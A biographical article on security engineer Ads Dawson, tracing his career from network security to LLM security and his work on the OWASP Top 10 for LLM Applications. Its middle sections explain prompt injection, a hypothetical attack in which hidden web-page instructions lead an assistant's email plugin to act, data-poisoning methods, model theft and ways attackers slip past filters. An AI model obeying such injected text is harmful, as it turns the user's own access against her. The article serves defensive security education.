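# Ads Dawson: from network and application security to AI red teaming

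## From a service desk to application security, 2013 to 2023

Ads (Adam) Dawson is a security engineer in Toronto who works on the security of large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text and generate text in reply. He is known mainly for his work on the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications and AIRTBench. The first is a ranked list of the main security risks in software that uses LLMs, and Dawson was a founding member and technical lead of the project. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit whose volunteers write free security guidance. AIRTBench, of which he is first author, is a 2025 benchmark from the company Dreadnode that measures how well LLMs can autonomously attack other AI systems. Ten years before joining the OWASP project, Dawson was an apprentice on an IT service desk in England. Most public information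 about the years in between comes from Dawson himself, either directly or through copies.

### The security trades

People in security divide their work into several trades, and Dawson has practised most of them.

Network security protects the connections between machines. Its basic tool is the firewall, which lets some traffic through and blocks the rest, and for a long time filtering traffic this way was most of the job. Justin Dolly, who became security chief at Sauce Labs the year before Dawson joined the company, started out as a network engineer in the late 1990s. He told Henriquez (2020), for the profile *Justin Dolly*, that a lot of security at that time was in the network, in firewalls, perimeters and the devices that carry private traffic over public lines. Dawson worked in this field at Vodafone as a senior network security engineer.

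A firewall can't do much about a mistake inside the software it guards. Suppose a shop's website shows a customer an invoice at an address ending in 1041. The customer changes the number to 1042 and gets somebody else's invoice. The firewall lets the request through because it looks like any other. The fault is in the program, which didn't check whether the invoice belonged to that customer. Application security is the work of finding and fixing such faults, and it is roughly what Dawson moved into at Sauce Labs.

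A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system, limited in time and scope, to find its weaknesses. On the podcast episode *Continuous Red Teaming in the AI Era*, from Bare Knuckles and Brass Tacks, Dawson described the usual arrangement for a standard web service: one test a year, against a standard OWASP list. He now sells such tests himself, partly through Bugcrowd, a company that connects businesses with outside hackers. ("Hacker" is a compliment in this line of work.)

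Bugcrowd also hosts bug bounties, programmes that pay outside researchers for reporting security flaws. In Atlassian's *Marketplace Bug Bounty Program*, for example, sellers on the software company's app store can enter their apps, and researchers around the world look for flaws in them. In a penetration test, by contrast, a company hires particular testers for a set period. Dawson has both reported flaws as a hacker and received reports as a customer.

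Red teaming, in the older sense, means imitating a real attacker against a whole organisation, as much to test whether the defenders notice as whether the attacker gets in. *Get to know our pentesters*, a Bugcrowd brochure (2025), labels Dawson a penetration tester and bug bounty hunter but not a red teamer, while the text beside the labels describes him as heavily involved in AI red teaming. AI red teaming means attacking an AI system with permission, to find security or safety failures before others do. The two descriptions are probably consistent, because a person can do this without ever having simulated an attack on a company's staff and servers.

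### Redcentric, Vodafone, Fortinet, Sauce Labs

The dates of Dawson's early jobs come from Stackforce's *Ads Dawson*, a recruitment site's copy of his LinkedIn profile. The copy is slightly unreliable, since its header puts him in Tampa, Florida, while the jobs underneath put him in Ontario. The Org, a site that collects professional profiles, has the same dates for 2013 to 2023, but both sites presumably drew on the same profile, so their agreement is evidence only that they copied it correctly. In interviews, Dawson has described much the same career without giving dates.

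Dawson started in March 2013 at Redcentric, a managed service provider that runs networks and other IT systems for other businesses. He spent eighteen months as a service desk apprentice and then a year in more senior support posts, first on the second line, which handles faults the desk can't fix, and from May 2015 as technical support lead. In November 2015 he became a network, security and voice engineer, and he left in March 2017. During the apprenticeship he took a BTEC Level 3 diploma, a vocational qualification at about the level of English school-leaving exams, and a basic networking certificate from Cisco, a network equipment maker.

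Stackforce lists skill tags for these jobs but almost nothing about duties, so what they taught him can only be inferred. One tag on the apprentice post is deep packet inspection, which means reading the contents of network traffic as well as the addresses on it. He seems to have kept the habit. The speaker biography for a talk, MLOps Community's *Guarding LLM and NLP APIs* (2023), describes him as a "networking veteran" who loves a good packet capture, a recording of traffic that an engineer can examine piece by piece. This habit helps with applications too, because somebody who reads the contents of the invoice request will see the number in it and wonder what happens when the number changes.

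From March 2017 to August 2018 Dawson worked for Vodafone in London. He then moved to Fortinet, a maker of firewalls, where he spent two and a half years in technical support and then five months, from March to August 2021, as senior escalation engineer. Judging by the titles, he probably went from running security equipment to dealing with its failures in customers' networks. He already knew some rival products, since The Org lists certificates from Palo Alto Networks and Juniper in 2016.

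An escalation engineer gets the cases that ordinary support couldn't resolve. The engineer usually reproduces the fault, records the traffic, rules out causes one at a time and gives the developers a report they can act on. A good report of a security flaw has nearly the same form. Dawson doesn't draw this connection himself, but in his essay *Breaking things for fun and profit* he tells beginners that a clear report can get a flaw fixed sooner, while a messy one may be ignored.

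Penetration testing first appears in the visible skill tags under his escalation role. That is weak evidence for when he began doing it, because people add such tags later and generously. The same profile lists DevSecOps, the practice of building security checks into how a company writes and releases software, under his 2015 job as technical support lead, where it would be an unusual duty.

In August 2021 he joined Sauce Labs as a senior security engineer, working remotely from Vancouver. Sauce Labs provides continuous testing, which organisations rely on to speed up their releases (Hainzinger, 2020, *Justin Dolly becomes Chief Security Officer at Sauce Labs*). The product was software, so a security engineer at such a firm presumably has to secure code as well as networks, and to automate many of the checks because new versions come out faster than anyone can inspect them by hand.

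His certificates are better evidence of the change than his job titles. According to The Org, he qualified in July 2022 as an analyst in Wireshark, the standard program for reading network traffic. From October his certificates were mostly in APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data from one another. He took a Postman course on API basics in October, an APIsec University course on API penetration testing in December, and another Postman course in January 2023. In December he also earned a certificate in Tines, a tool for automating security work. Two red teaming certificates from Willis College, in Canada, followed in March 2023. Several of these were short online courses, so they are evidence of his interests but not of his skill.

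At least one date on the list is doubtful. The Org dates a specialist certificate in Fortinet's mail-security product to June 2013, three months into the apprenticeship and five years before he worked for Fortinet.

He left Sauce Labs in February 2023 and joined the LLM developer Cohere in March. He later told the podcast WE'RE IN!, in *Ads Dawson on developing the OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Models*, that he was between roles when he found the Cohere job, his first in AI, and that he had been "incredibly lucky".

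### His own account

Bugcrowd's *Hacker Spotlight*, a profile built around an interview, gives the fullest short account of this story in his own words. The aggregator Plushcap credits it to Azad and dates it 23 October 2024, the month Dawson moved from Cohere to Dreadnode. The profile follows his career from an apprenticeship at a managed service provider, which he started with no computer science education, through networking, network penetration testing and application security to LLMs. He explains his turn to attacking networks by saying that he already knew how to build and run them, so "why not learn how to break them?"

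The tools he names there support this. They include Wireshark and Nmap, which finds the machines and open services on a network, as well as Burp Suite and ZAP, which intercept and alter traffic between a browser and a website. He seems to have kept his network skills when he took up application security.

Dawson also gives advice in the profile, and his advice to companies suggests that he has had reports rejected. He says a company that rejects a report should explain why and stay open to changing its mind. Companies should also tell hackers when the product changes, and check that their scope is clear and their conditions for accepting a report are achievable. He advises hackers to read the material properly instead of skimming it, and not to get too attached to their favourite tools. Bugcrowd makes its money from hackers like Dawson, so it has an incentive to present him well.

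Dawson's MLOps Community biography describes him as "mainly self-taught", which fits the record better than his statement on WE'RE IN! that he had no education in the field at all. In the essay, which dates from August 2025 according to Bugcrowd's author page, he also claims "zero academic background or formal coding experience". None of these profiles lists a university degree, but he has the diploma and earned certificates over a decade. His formal training was vocational and mostly in networking.

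His accounts of how he started also differ. On a panel, MLOps Community's *Security and Privacy* (2024), he said that he started as a network engineer, then moved into network penetration testing and later web APIs. On the podcast Bare Knuckles and Brass Tacks, he said he had started as a network penetration tester. None of his job titles before 2023 mentions network penetration testing, and both his job history and the apprenticeship in his Bugcrowd profile support the panel version. On the podcast, he was probably counting from when the work became interesting. It is unclear when and for whom he tested networks. He may have done so as part of his Vodafone or Fortinet jobs, or in the evenings.

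### How many years of experience

Biographies of Dawson disagree about how long his experience is and what counts towards it. *Ads Dawson*, from ISC2, the training body behind several security certificates, makes one of the bolder claims. It credits him with over 13 years of expertise in red teaming, penetration testing and MLSecOps, the security practice for building, training and running machine learning models.

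| Source | Date | Figure | Implied start |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLOps Community | November 2023 | over eleven years in application, network and cyber security | 2012 or earlier |
| Bugcrowd, profile | October 2024 | about six years of hacking | 2018 |
| Bugcrowd, brochure | August 2025 | about seven years of hacking | 2018 |
| Ads, essay | August 2025 | about 15 years in the industry | 2010 |
| Stackforce, summary | about April 2026 | over thirteen years of offensive security work | early 2013 or before |
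| Stackforce, Bugcrowd job entry | 2025 or 2026 | more than 15 years of offensive security | 2011 or earlier |
| ISC2 | undated | over 13 years of red teaming, penetration testing and MLSecOps | unknown |

If the job history is right, the larger figures can't all be years spent attacking systems. Stackforce made its copy around April 2026, and thirteen years before that is about when Dawson started on the service desk. Fifteen years before, he hadn't started his first listed job. ISC2's figure is odder still, because he had no machine learning job before 2023. Even the mildest claim, "over eleven years" from November 2023, is a few months more than the record supports.

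All of this could have been done in good faith. People count their total years of work and, when they change speciality, attach that total to the new one. Dawson may also have done earlier work that he never listed.

Bugcrowd's figures are the most believable because they are the smallest and specifically about hacking, and because two documents ten months apart both point to 2018, the year Dawson joined Fortinet. The documents aren't independent, though, since the brochure reuses sentences from the profile and somebody evidently added a year to the figure.

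More seriously, the brochure credits Dawson with the CCIE, Cisco's expert-level qualification, and the Certified Ethical Hacker certificate. Neither is on The Org's list, which runs to April 2023, though he may have earned them later. The brochure's list of his top 21 skills, from Android to static code review, includes neither networking nor AI and is identical to the list for Alex Pick, a reverse engineer who appears two pages later. Somebody seems to have pasted one man's skills into the other's profile, and could have made the same mistake with the certificates.

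According to his job history and the Bugcrowd figures, Dawson had worked in IT for ten years when he joined Cohere in March 2023. He had done some hacking for about five of those years and had spent eighteen months as a security engineer at a software company. He listed no experience in machine learning.

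## Securing language models at Cohere, 2023 to 2024

Cohere is a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses. Three former computer science students from Toronto founded it, and in 2026 the Canadian government announced an investment of up to $1.6 billion, according to the University of Toronto's *AI company Cohere, founded by U of T alumni*. Cohere's current products, listed in its *North 2*, include models that write text, models that help software search a firm's documents, and North, a platform for AI agents. Customers can run the software privately. In 2023 Cohere mostly offered developers a platform for building their own language tools, so a security engineer there had to consider both the models and what customers might connect to them.

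Dawson joined Cohere in March 2023 while between jobs, by luck as he tells it. He told WE'RE IN! that he then joined the OWASP project to sharpen his skills and "chucked [himself] in the deep end". He was a Senior Security Engineer in June 2023 and still in December. His Cohere author page, where his latest post dates from August 2024, lists him as Staff Security Engineer, usually the next rank up, so he was probably promoted in 2024. Stackforce lists the higher title for his whole time there, presumably because his profile showed only the last one. Cohere seems to have had no chief information security officer in those years, since it later announced Jaya Baloo as its first.

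### Talks, tests and ratings

Less than four months into the job, Dawson spoke at the Apidays conference with Jared Krause, a software developer at Cohere. *Securing LLM and NLP APIs* (Dawson and Krause, 2023) concentrated on three dangers: jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules; training data poisoning, which is planting bad material in the text a model learns from; and prompt injection, which is text that makes an LLM depart from its instructions. An injection is direct if the user types it and indirect if it arrives in outside content, such as a web page.

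They credited other researchers for most of their examples. In one, a model invents the name of a software package, and an attacker publishes malicious code under that name and waits for programmers to install it. The countermeasures they reported from Cohere were all forms of testing: regularly trying prompt injection on the models, benchmarking the results, and adding LLM scans to the usual quality checks. Such tests measure how often known attacks succeed, but they don't limit the damage from an unknown one.

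In July 2023 Cohere began working with Lakera, an AI security company whose staff also red-teamed Cohere's model. The two firms produced a security playbook and a guide to prompt injection attacks. Dawson said the exercises helped Cohere find weak points and strengthen its defences early, but he didn't say what the weak points were.

The same model then went to DEF CON 31, a hacker convention held that August, where the public could attack it. Mislove (2023), writing for the White House in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, described the exercise as the first public event of its kind. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people sent more than 165,000 messages, about 74 each, to models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Cohere staff also helped write the findings report,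 which OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* reproduces in part. Dawson's own role is unclear, but he was probably close to the event, since his November 2023 talk for MLOps Community included "insider news" from it.

Dawson's part in Bugcrowd's vulnerability ratings is better documented. Bugcrowd keeps a public list that ranks types of security flaw by priority, and companies use it to decide which reports to reward and how much to pay. In December 2023, Bugcrowd added LLM flaws to the list for the first time. Its *Defining and Prioritizing AI Vulnerabilities for Security Testing* thanks Dawson for inspiring the update and contributing to it, and Bugcrowd (2023) calls him a key contributor in its press release.

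The new list rated prompt injection, careless handling of model output and training data poisoning P1, the top priority, and excessive agency, where a model has more powers than its makers intended, P2. Dawson said the main aim was to show how a flaw in a model can trigger a flaw in the surrounding application, or vice versa, which is a good reason to list both kinds together. The P1 rating for prompt injection is harder to justify, because Bugcrowd's definition includes jailbreaking through role-play. A trick that only makes a chatbot swear would get the same rating as one that empties a bank account. It is unclear who chose the ratings.

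### The argument of "The state of AI security"

A week before that release, Dawson explained his views at length in *The state of AI security* (2023), a post on Cohere's blog. He argues that LLM security combines traditional web security, MLSecOps and some new concerns. Machine learning teams used to have their own development cycle, separate from that of web developers. Companies then began connecting models directly to web applications, and each side inherited the other's problems.

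Rate limiting, a cap on how many requests a user can make, helps protect both web applications and LLMs. Web developers have long used it to stop people from overloading a service. With an LLM, it also hinders attackers who try to build a copy of the model by collecting its answers to many questions. Prompt injection, however, is a weakness that older web applications didn't have, because it depends on how a model responds to language.

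Dawson advises companies to treat APIs as "inherently untrustworthy", and he warns that letting a model create, read, change or delete company data adds further risk. Plugins let a model do things outside the conversation, such as reading a web page or sending an email. He says developers should treat them as potentially untrustworthy, tell users which plugin is running and what data it handles, and have a person oversee high-stakes actions. He considers any plugin that handles personal data or acts in the user's name high-risk.

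This is sensible advice, but the article makes many recommendations and ranks few of them, so a small team couldn't tell where to start. Dawson admits that adding security to a running system is difficult and that checks can slow development. He also asks companies for safe harbour policies, which protect researchers from legal action when they report flaws in good faith. Dawson, a bug bounty hunter, stands to benefit from these policies, as do the companies.

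### Prompt injection and SQL injection

In both the article and the podcast, Dawson compares prompt injection with SQL injection, one of the best-known attacks on websites. Programs use SQL, a language, to query databases. A poorly designed website inserts whatever a visitor types directly into an SQL command. If the visitor types a piece of SQL instead of, say, a name, the database may run it. In both attacks, the system follows instructions in text that its designers meant to be data.

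SQL injection has a dependable fix. Because SQL has a fixed grammar, a programmer can send the database a command with a blank in it and send the visitor's text separately. The database puts the text in the blank and never runs it as a command. An LLM has no such blank, because the company's instructions, the user's question and the contents of a web page all reach it as one run of text. Developers can label the web page as untrusted and train the model to follow the label, but they can't guarantee that it will.

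Dawson told WE'RE IN! that SQL injection uses structured input, while prompt injection is "free flowing text" that an attacker can phrase in countless ways. He likens it to fuzzing, which means feeding a program masses of odd input to see what breaks. He is right, and this is why a list of forbidden phrases offers little protection. But SQL attacks can also be written in many ways, so variety can't fully explain why prompt injection is harder to stop. Keeping input separate from the database command stops SQL attacks without having to recognise them. LLMs have no similar defence, which is probably the bigger problem.

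### From a web page to an email account

If nobody can reliably keep hostile instructions away from a model, the remaining option is to limit what happens after the model reads them. One of the article's three cases is an attack in which hostile instructions in outside content get a model to call a plugin the user never asked for. Dawson describes it in general terms, so the details here are invented.

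Suppose a customer has an assistant with two plugins, one that reads web pages and one that sends email from her account. She asks it to summarize a page in which an attacker has hidden instructions. Dawson points out that the instructions can be invisible to her as long as the model can read them. The attack then has to cross several trust boundaries, which are points where information or a request passes from a less trusted place to a more trusted one.

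| Boundary | What the attacker achieves | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Web page to model | The model reads the hidden instructions along with her request | Treat everything the page-reading plugin returns as untrusted, and screen it |
| Model to email plugin | The model asks the plugin to send a message she never requested | Require her approval before one plugin's output can set off another plugin |
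| Email plugin to her account | The plugin sends the message with her full rights | Give the plugin only the rights it needs, such as drafting without sending |
| Model to browser | The model's reply contains a script, which her browser runs | Check the reply and neutralise any code before displaying it |

The model in this story is a confused deputy, security engineers' term for a program that is tricked into using its legitimate powers for someone who lacks them. Dawson and Krause had already used the term in their Apidays talk for an attack through a ChatGPT plugin on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The browser attack is cross-site scripting, an old web problem in which an attacker's script runs inside a site the user trusts and can steal the token that keeps her logged in.

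Limiting the plugin's rights is the strongest of these controls, because a plugin that can't send email won't send one, whatever text the web page contains. Screening the page is weaker because it depends on recognising hostile text, which nobody can do reliably. Approval works if the customer reads what she approves, but a person who sees twenty such requests a day may stop reading. It also helps if ordinary code writes the approval message and shows the real recipient and text, because an attacker could influence a message written by the model.

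In the article, Dawson calls the plugin attack cross-plugin request forgery and mistakenly describes it as tricking the user's browser. The older web attack it is named after works that way, but in the plugin version the attacker tricks the model, and the browser may play no part. A company that protected only the browser would therefore leave the email account exposed.

### Filters

Another of Dawson's cases is the theft of training data. Researchers had got a model to repeat some of its training text word for word, and he cites a prediction that an attacker willing to pay for more queries could extract about a gigabyte. He recommends an input blocklist or an output filter designed for that exploit. He also writes that the underlying causes, including models' tendency to memorise, need continuing research and red teaming.

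Filtering is reasonable against a known exploit, since a narrow filter takes little effort. Filters are much weaker as a general defence because attackers can use other methods that Dawson lists in the article, such as switching languages, disguising a request as a game, or extracting a secret in small pieces so that no single message looks suspicious. In June 2024 he told the podcast that "you just have to ask the right thing" to get a model to produce malware, whatever its guardrails.

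Later evidence supports the gloomier view. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, a working draft from July 2026, writes that attackers can still construct input that produces specific results they choose. He is giving a general assessment and did not measure any filter, but he probably would not have written this if filters had solved the problem. A company in the email example should probably screen web pages anyway, and design the rest of the system as though the screening had failed.

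### The Ray flaw

The article is least reliable on its remaining case, a supply chain attack, in which attackers reach a company through software it got from someone else. The software in this case is Ray, Anyscale's open-source framework for spreading machine learning work across many computers. Dawson writes that a flaw catalogued as CVE-2023-48023 let attackers inject commands through a function called log_proxy, using either raw web requests or Ray's tools for submitting jobs, and that by default they needed no login.

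NIST, the US standards agency that maintains the national vulnerability database, instead describes the flaw in log_proxy as server-side request forgery (*CVE-2023-48023 Detail*). In this kind of attack, an attacker gets the server to send requests on the attacker's behalf, possibly to internal systems that outsiders can't reach. Running code by submitting jobs is a separate flaw, recorded in NIST's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023). Dawson seems to have merged the two, because he gives the correct category number for request forgery but presents the forgery as a consequence of the command injection.

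Both records were less than two weeks old when he published, and Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads* also swapped the two numbers.

Still, the mistake affects the remedy. Dawson advises companies to keep inventories of their software components and to patch automatically where needed. That would have dealt with the request forgery, which Anyscale had fixed by version 2.8.1, according to Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024). But the job submission flaw still had no fix in March 2024, so if a company upgraded and did nothing else, anyone who could reach its Ray system could still have run code on it.

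Anyscale had left it that way on purpose. Its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) explains that Ray is meant to run whatever code its users send, so customers must keep untrusted machines away from it. The company feared that a built-in login would give customers false confidence, though it promised to add one. NIST marks both flaws as disputed, and its record for the job submission flaw now mentions optional token authentication from version 2.52.0. In 2023 the main protection was a closed network, something Dawson had spent years working on.

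### Threat modelling, safety and attackers

Dawson's fullest spoken account of his views from this period is his 26 June 2024 interview on WE'RE IN!, a podcast from the security company Synack. The transcript is more reliable than Synack's episode page, which includes two "notable quotes" from Dawson that don't appear in the transcript.

The host asked how a large company should approach AI if it wanted a chatbot for its website, tools for its staff and AI-written code. Dawson recommended threat modelling, which means working out what could attack a system, how, and what to do about it. He wants it to start in the design phase, with developers taking part, and his basic question is "what exactly are you adding?" He said much of a chatbot application still needs ordinary network and infrastructure controls. The new risks depend on the design. A company using an open-source model has little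 reason to worry about theft of the model, but it should worry about leaks if it connects the model to an internal database. He treats the OWASP list as a set of possible risks to check, some of which won't apply.

Timing matters in the email example because a developer can easily decide at the design stage that a plugin may draft messages but not send them. Removing the ability to send would be much harder once customers rely on it.

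Dawson doubted that there would ever be one global meaning of "safe" AI. He associated the word with a model staying inside its ethical guardrails, and said that countries and people with different backgrounds will disagree about where those belong. He also asked who has the authority to enforce such policies. His view is convincing for what a model may say about politics, for which the host offered Tiananmen Square as an example. It is less convincing for security, because people in almost any country would agree that an assistant shouldn't email their files to a stranger.

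The host also asked whether AI would help attackers or defenders more over the following year. Dawson said defenders had long used AI, for instance to spot unusual network traffic, but he thought attackers were "probably ahead", mainly because generated images and speech had become so good. His example was a fake picture of a US government building on fire, which had spread on Twitter and, by his account, let somebody profit from the movement in share prices. His source was a report on Twitter, and he gave no other evidence for the profit.

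Deepfakes deceive people, so they are weak evidence of whether software's attackers or defenders were ahead. Rescorla's 2026 draft is more direct, stating that existing models can mount sophisticated cyber attacks. He confirms that attackers have gained a lot, but Dawson was comparing them with defenders.

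## The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications

OWASP co-founder Jeff Williams wrote its first ranked list, a top ten for web applications, in 2001 because few developers knew how to secure a website. In spring 2023 Steve Wilson, then chief product officer at Contrast Security, found no comprehensive guide to the weaknesses of LLMs. He drafted one alone over a weekend, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*.

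Wilson had ChatGPT's help with the draft, so "alone" is not quite accurate. In a chapter of his O'Reilly book, *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, he says that he used it to summarise research papers, showed it examples from the web list and asked for an LLM list in the same format. He then sent the draft to Williams, a colleague at Contrast Security, without telling him that ChatGPT had written most of it, and Williams encouraged him.

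OWASP approved the project in May 2023 and released version 1.0 in August. Version 1.1 followed on 16 October and kept the same ten risks in the same order. By then nearly 500 people had joined, and over 125 of them were active contributors.

Each risk's entry contains a description, examples, attack scenarios and countermeasures. According to OWASP (2023), volunteers brainstormed for a month, wrote up 43 threats and cut them to ten in several rounds of voting. Small teams then worked on the entries, and the public could comment. John Sotiropoulos, a core member, told Infosecurity Magazine that the team ranked risks by sophistication and relevance to how people use LLMs. Prompt injection came first because it affects every model, however a company uses it, while insecure plugin design came seventh because it affects only applications with plugins. A high rank therefore partly means that a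 problem is common, and a low-ranked risk may still be the worst one for a particular company.

Most of the debate happens on Slack. Dawson told WE'RE IN! that the project has a main channel and one for each vulnerability, where anybody can challenge the current text. People who submit a successful entry usually maintain it. The prompt injection channel became so busy that he muted it to get some work done.

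### Founding member or co-founder

Dawson said on the podcast that he joined the project after Wilson had set it up and got it through OWASP's approval. He joined after seeing what he thought was a LinkedIn post. On the project's GitHub page, OWASP also credits Wilson with the first version. The summary of Dawson's November 2023 talk for MLOps Community, however, describes the project as "co-founded by Ads".

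The podcast's description of Dawson as a "founding member" is fair. OWASP lists him on its core team page as an expert, among fifteen people who had especially key roles in version 1.0 and whom the project chose to help govern it. He must have joined between May and August 2023, at most a few months after the project was founded.

Dawson rose quickly in the project. The introduction to version 1.1 ends with the names of Wilson, as project lead, and Dawson, as release lead for that version and lead for the vulnerability entries. According to MLOps Community's talk summary, he "owns" the three entries on training data poisoning, sensitive information disclosure and model theft. He told the podcast that he had submitted a few of the vulnerabilities and managed their upkeep. Other volunteers reviewed and refined the text, so he may not have written every sentence in those entries.

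### Training data poisoning

Training data poisoning, third on the 2023 list, can teach a model something false, biased or dangerous. It is hard to prevent because much of the training text comes from websites that the developers don't control. Dawson's example on the podcast was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. He said developers who train on it can't verify the data's integrity because they don't own it. He made a similar point about public code, some of which is malware. A model that learns from it may suggest bad code to programmers.

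The entry covers pre-training, the first general round of training, and fine-tuning, further training on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. It also covers embedding, which turns text into numbers a model can work with.

An attacker can poison a dataset without breaking into anything. The entry links to Dawson's diagrams of two such methods. Split-view poisoning exploits datasets that are lists of web addresses. The attacker buys a lapsed domain on the list and puts new content there, and anyone who later downloads the dataset gets that content. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits a site such as Wikipedia just before an archive takes its regular snapshot. The false text stays in the archive even if an editor soon removes it from the site.

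Dawson's team recommends recording where training data came from, vetting the sources, filtering out statistical outliers and testing the finished model for signs of tampering. The outlier filter is probably the weakest against a careful attacker, because a well-written false article looks much like a true one. Developers can use a more exact and specific check against split-view poisoning than those the entry recommends. They can store a digital fingerprint of each page when they compile the list and reject any page that no longer matches, though they will also lose pages whose owners made innocent changes.

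This entry also overlaps with Dawson's next one, which covers leaks. One example in this entry is a user who unknowingly puts confidential data into a model's training, and the model later repeats it to somebody else.

### Sensitive information disclosure

Sensitive information disclosure, ranked sixth in the 2023 list, happens when an LLM application reveals personal data, trade secrets or other confidential material in its replies. The model may have memorised the material in training, or the company may have fed customers' messages back into the model. A filter on the replies may also have failed to catch it. An attacker can cause a leak with carefully written prompts, and an ordinary user can cause one by accident.

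Least privilege means giving each user and program only the access it needs, and the entry's most useful advice is to apply it to training. Suppose a company fine-tunes an assistant for all its staff on personnel files that include salaries. The model doesn't record who may read which fact, so any employee might get it to reveal the boss's pay. Leaving salaries out of the training data prevents the model from memorising them. An assistant that needs salaries can look them up in a database that checks who is asking, so the team recommends strict access controls on outside data sources.

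A developer can also instruct the model not to reveal certain kinds of data. The team accepts that this provides some protection but warns that the model may not obey and that prompt injection can get around the instructions. It also wants companies to explain how they use customers' data and to let customers opt out of its use in training. The entry's references include the terms of use of Cohere, Dawson's employer at the time.

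### Model theft

Model theft was tenth on the 2023 list. An attacker can steal a model's files by breaking into badly configured storage, or a disgruntled employee can leak them. An attacker can also copy a model by training another one on its answers. The copy is only partial, and some of the answers will be nonsense. But researchers had already used one LLM to write training examples for another, and according to the entry, an attacker could do the same to imitate a commercial model.

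Thieves can use the stolen model to sell a competing service, or search it for confidential information. They can also practise attacks on it in private before trying them on the original.

Access controls and audit logs help protect the files but do little to stop someone from copying the model through its API, because that person may be a paying customer with a valid account. To counter this, the team recommends limiting the number of requests and watching for suspicious patterns. Limits make copying slower and more expensive, but an attacker can spread the requests across many accounts. The team also lists watermarking, which hides a detectable pattern in a model's output. This may help a company prove that somebody copied its model, but only after the copy has been made.

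### The second version

In April 2024 OWASP put Dawson in charge of the second version of the list, while Wilson kept overall direction of the project. The timetable allowed two weeks in April for votes on the existing entries and a month from mid-May for new proposals. Volunteers would vote on the proposals in June, merge and cut them in July, and analyse data and vote on the ranking in August. Publication was due on 1 October. In 2023 the core team had hoped to release version 2.0 early in 2024, so it was already late when Dawson took over.

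Dawson called the second version "definitely challenging" on WE'RE IN!, while the project was still accepting proposals. Volunteers could suggest anything, and one had suggested a top 20. The scope was also uncertain. He said he had at one point firmly favoured limiting it to LLM applications, but the project had just widened its charter to cover generative AI in general. According to OWASP's GitHub records, he also merged a change into the project's files on 25 May, so he did some of the editing as well as organising other people.

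OWASP (2024) dates the finished document 17 November 2024, nearly seven weeks later than planned, and calls it the 2025 edition. Dawson had moved to Dreadnode in October. It is unclear whether his move was related to the delay.

His exact authority over the result is also unclear. OWASP's press release quotes Wilson as project lead and Scott Clinton as co-lead but doesn't quote Dawson. ISC2 calls him the list's technical lead. The titles are compatible if Wilson and Clinton ran the project and Dawson looked after the list's contents, which is roughly the division of work OWASP announced in April.

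### What happened to the three entries

OWASP published a third edition in August 2026. Dawson's three risks appear in both later editions, but only disclosure kept its name.

| Risk in 2023 | 2023 rank | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data poisoning | 3 | 4, as data and model poisoning | 5, as data and model poisoning |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
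| Model theft | 10 | No separate entry; folded into unbounded consumption, ranked 10 | No separate entry; part of unbounded consumption, ranked 6 |

Disclosure rose the most in the ranking. Wilson explained in Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI* that developers often assume an LLM will protect private data by itself, and that the project had repeatedly seen LLMs fail to do so. Later evidence supports the higher rank. The 2026 team compared the volunteers' votes with records of real incidents, and according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), disclosure was the only entry on which the two fully agreed.

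Poisoning fell a place in each edition even though its scope grew. Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* notes that the 2025 entry expanded from tampering with data to include tampering with models, and the 2026 entry also covers attacks on fine-tuning. In the latest edition, excessive agency rose from sixth to third and pushed poisoning and supply chain risks down one place each, so poisoning's latest fall isn't evidence that it became less dangerous.

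Unbounded consumption means letting people use a model without proper limits, so that an attacker can overload it, run up huge bills or clone it. Including model theft under this new heading makes sense when the thief copies the model through an API, since rate limiting helps against all three attacks, an overlap Dawson had already pointed out. The heading is a poor fit for theft by the disgruntled employee, who can take the model's files without sending it any requests.

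Invicti attributes the entry's rise to sixth place in 2026 to costs rather than theft. An attacker can now trigger very expensive computation almost for free, especially with models that reason at length before answering.

### Dawson's criticisms of the list

Dawson has criticised the list more openly than people usually criticise their own projects. In his December 2023 article for Cohere, he wrote that it does not cover everything needed to run an LLM application and overlooks risks in model development, such as split-view and frontrunning poisoning.

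These examples are odd, because Dawson's own entry in version 1.1, released eight weeks earlier, names both methods and includes the links to his diagrams. He may have meant that a mention and two links weren't enough. His broader point is still right, because the project deliberately limited itself to applications, and a company that trains its own models needs further guidance. He refers such readers to a separate top ten for MLSecOps. He also recommends OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard, a more rigorous set of requirements for ordinary software.

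Dawson told WE'RE IN! that many entries aren't "as contextual as I would like". He gave the example of model theft, one of his own entries, which matters little to users of open-source models. This is a fair complaint about any ranked list. Sotiropoulos's explanation of the ranking helps a little, since a risk that affects few companies tends to rank near the bottom, but a company that has spent millions on a private model should still put theft well above tenth.

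Dawson recommends treating the list as a starting point. He advises companies to build their own frameworks and categories with help from several teams, and to use threat modelling to identify which risks apply. This is good advice for a company with a security department, but a firm with two developers may get no further than the top ten, so the choice and order of entries matter a lot for that firm.

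### Votes and incidents

Until 2026 the ranking depended mainly on expert votes, and experts can all be wrong in the same way. Some also have a commercial interest, since companies that sell protection against a risk have a reason to want it near the top. The sponsors of the 2025 edition included Synack, which produces WE'RE IN!, and Lakera, which had tested Cohere's model. There is no sign that sponsors influenced a vote.

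Dawson said in 2024 that collecting and analysing data would be critical to the second version, and his timetable set aside a month for analysis and ranking. OWASP first checked the ranking against a large set of real incidents in 2026, when the team collected 7,714 incidents from public databases. Of these, 6,639 (about 86%) had enough detail to be classified by risk. Votes counted for about 75% of the final ranking and incidents for 25%.

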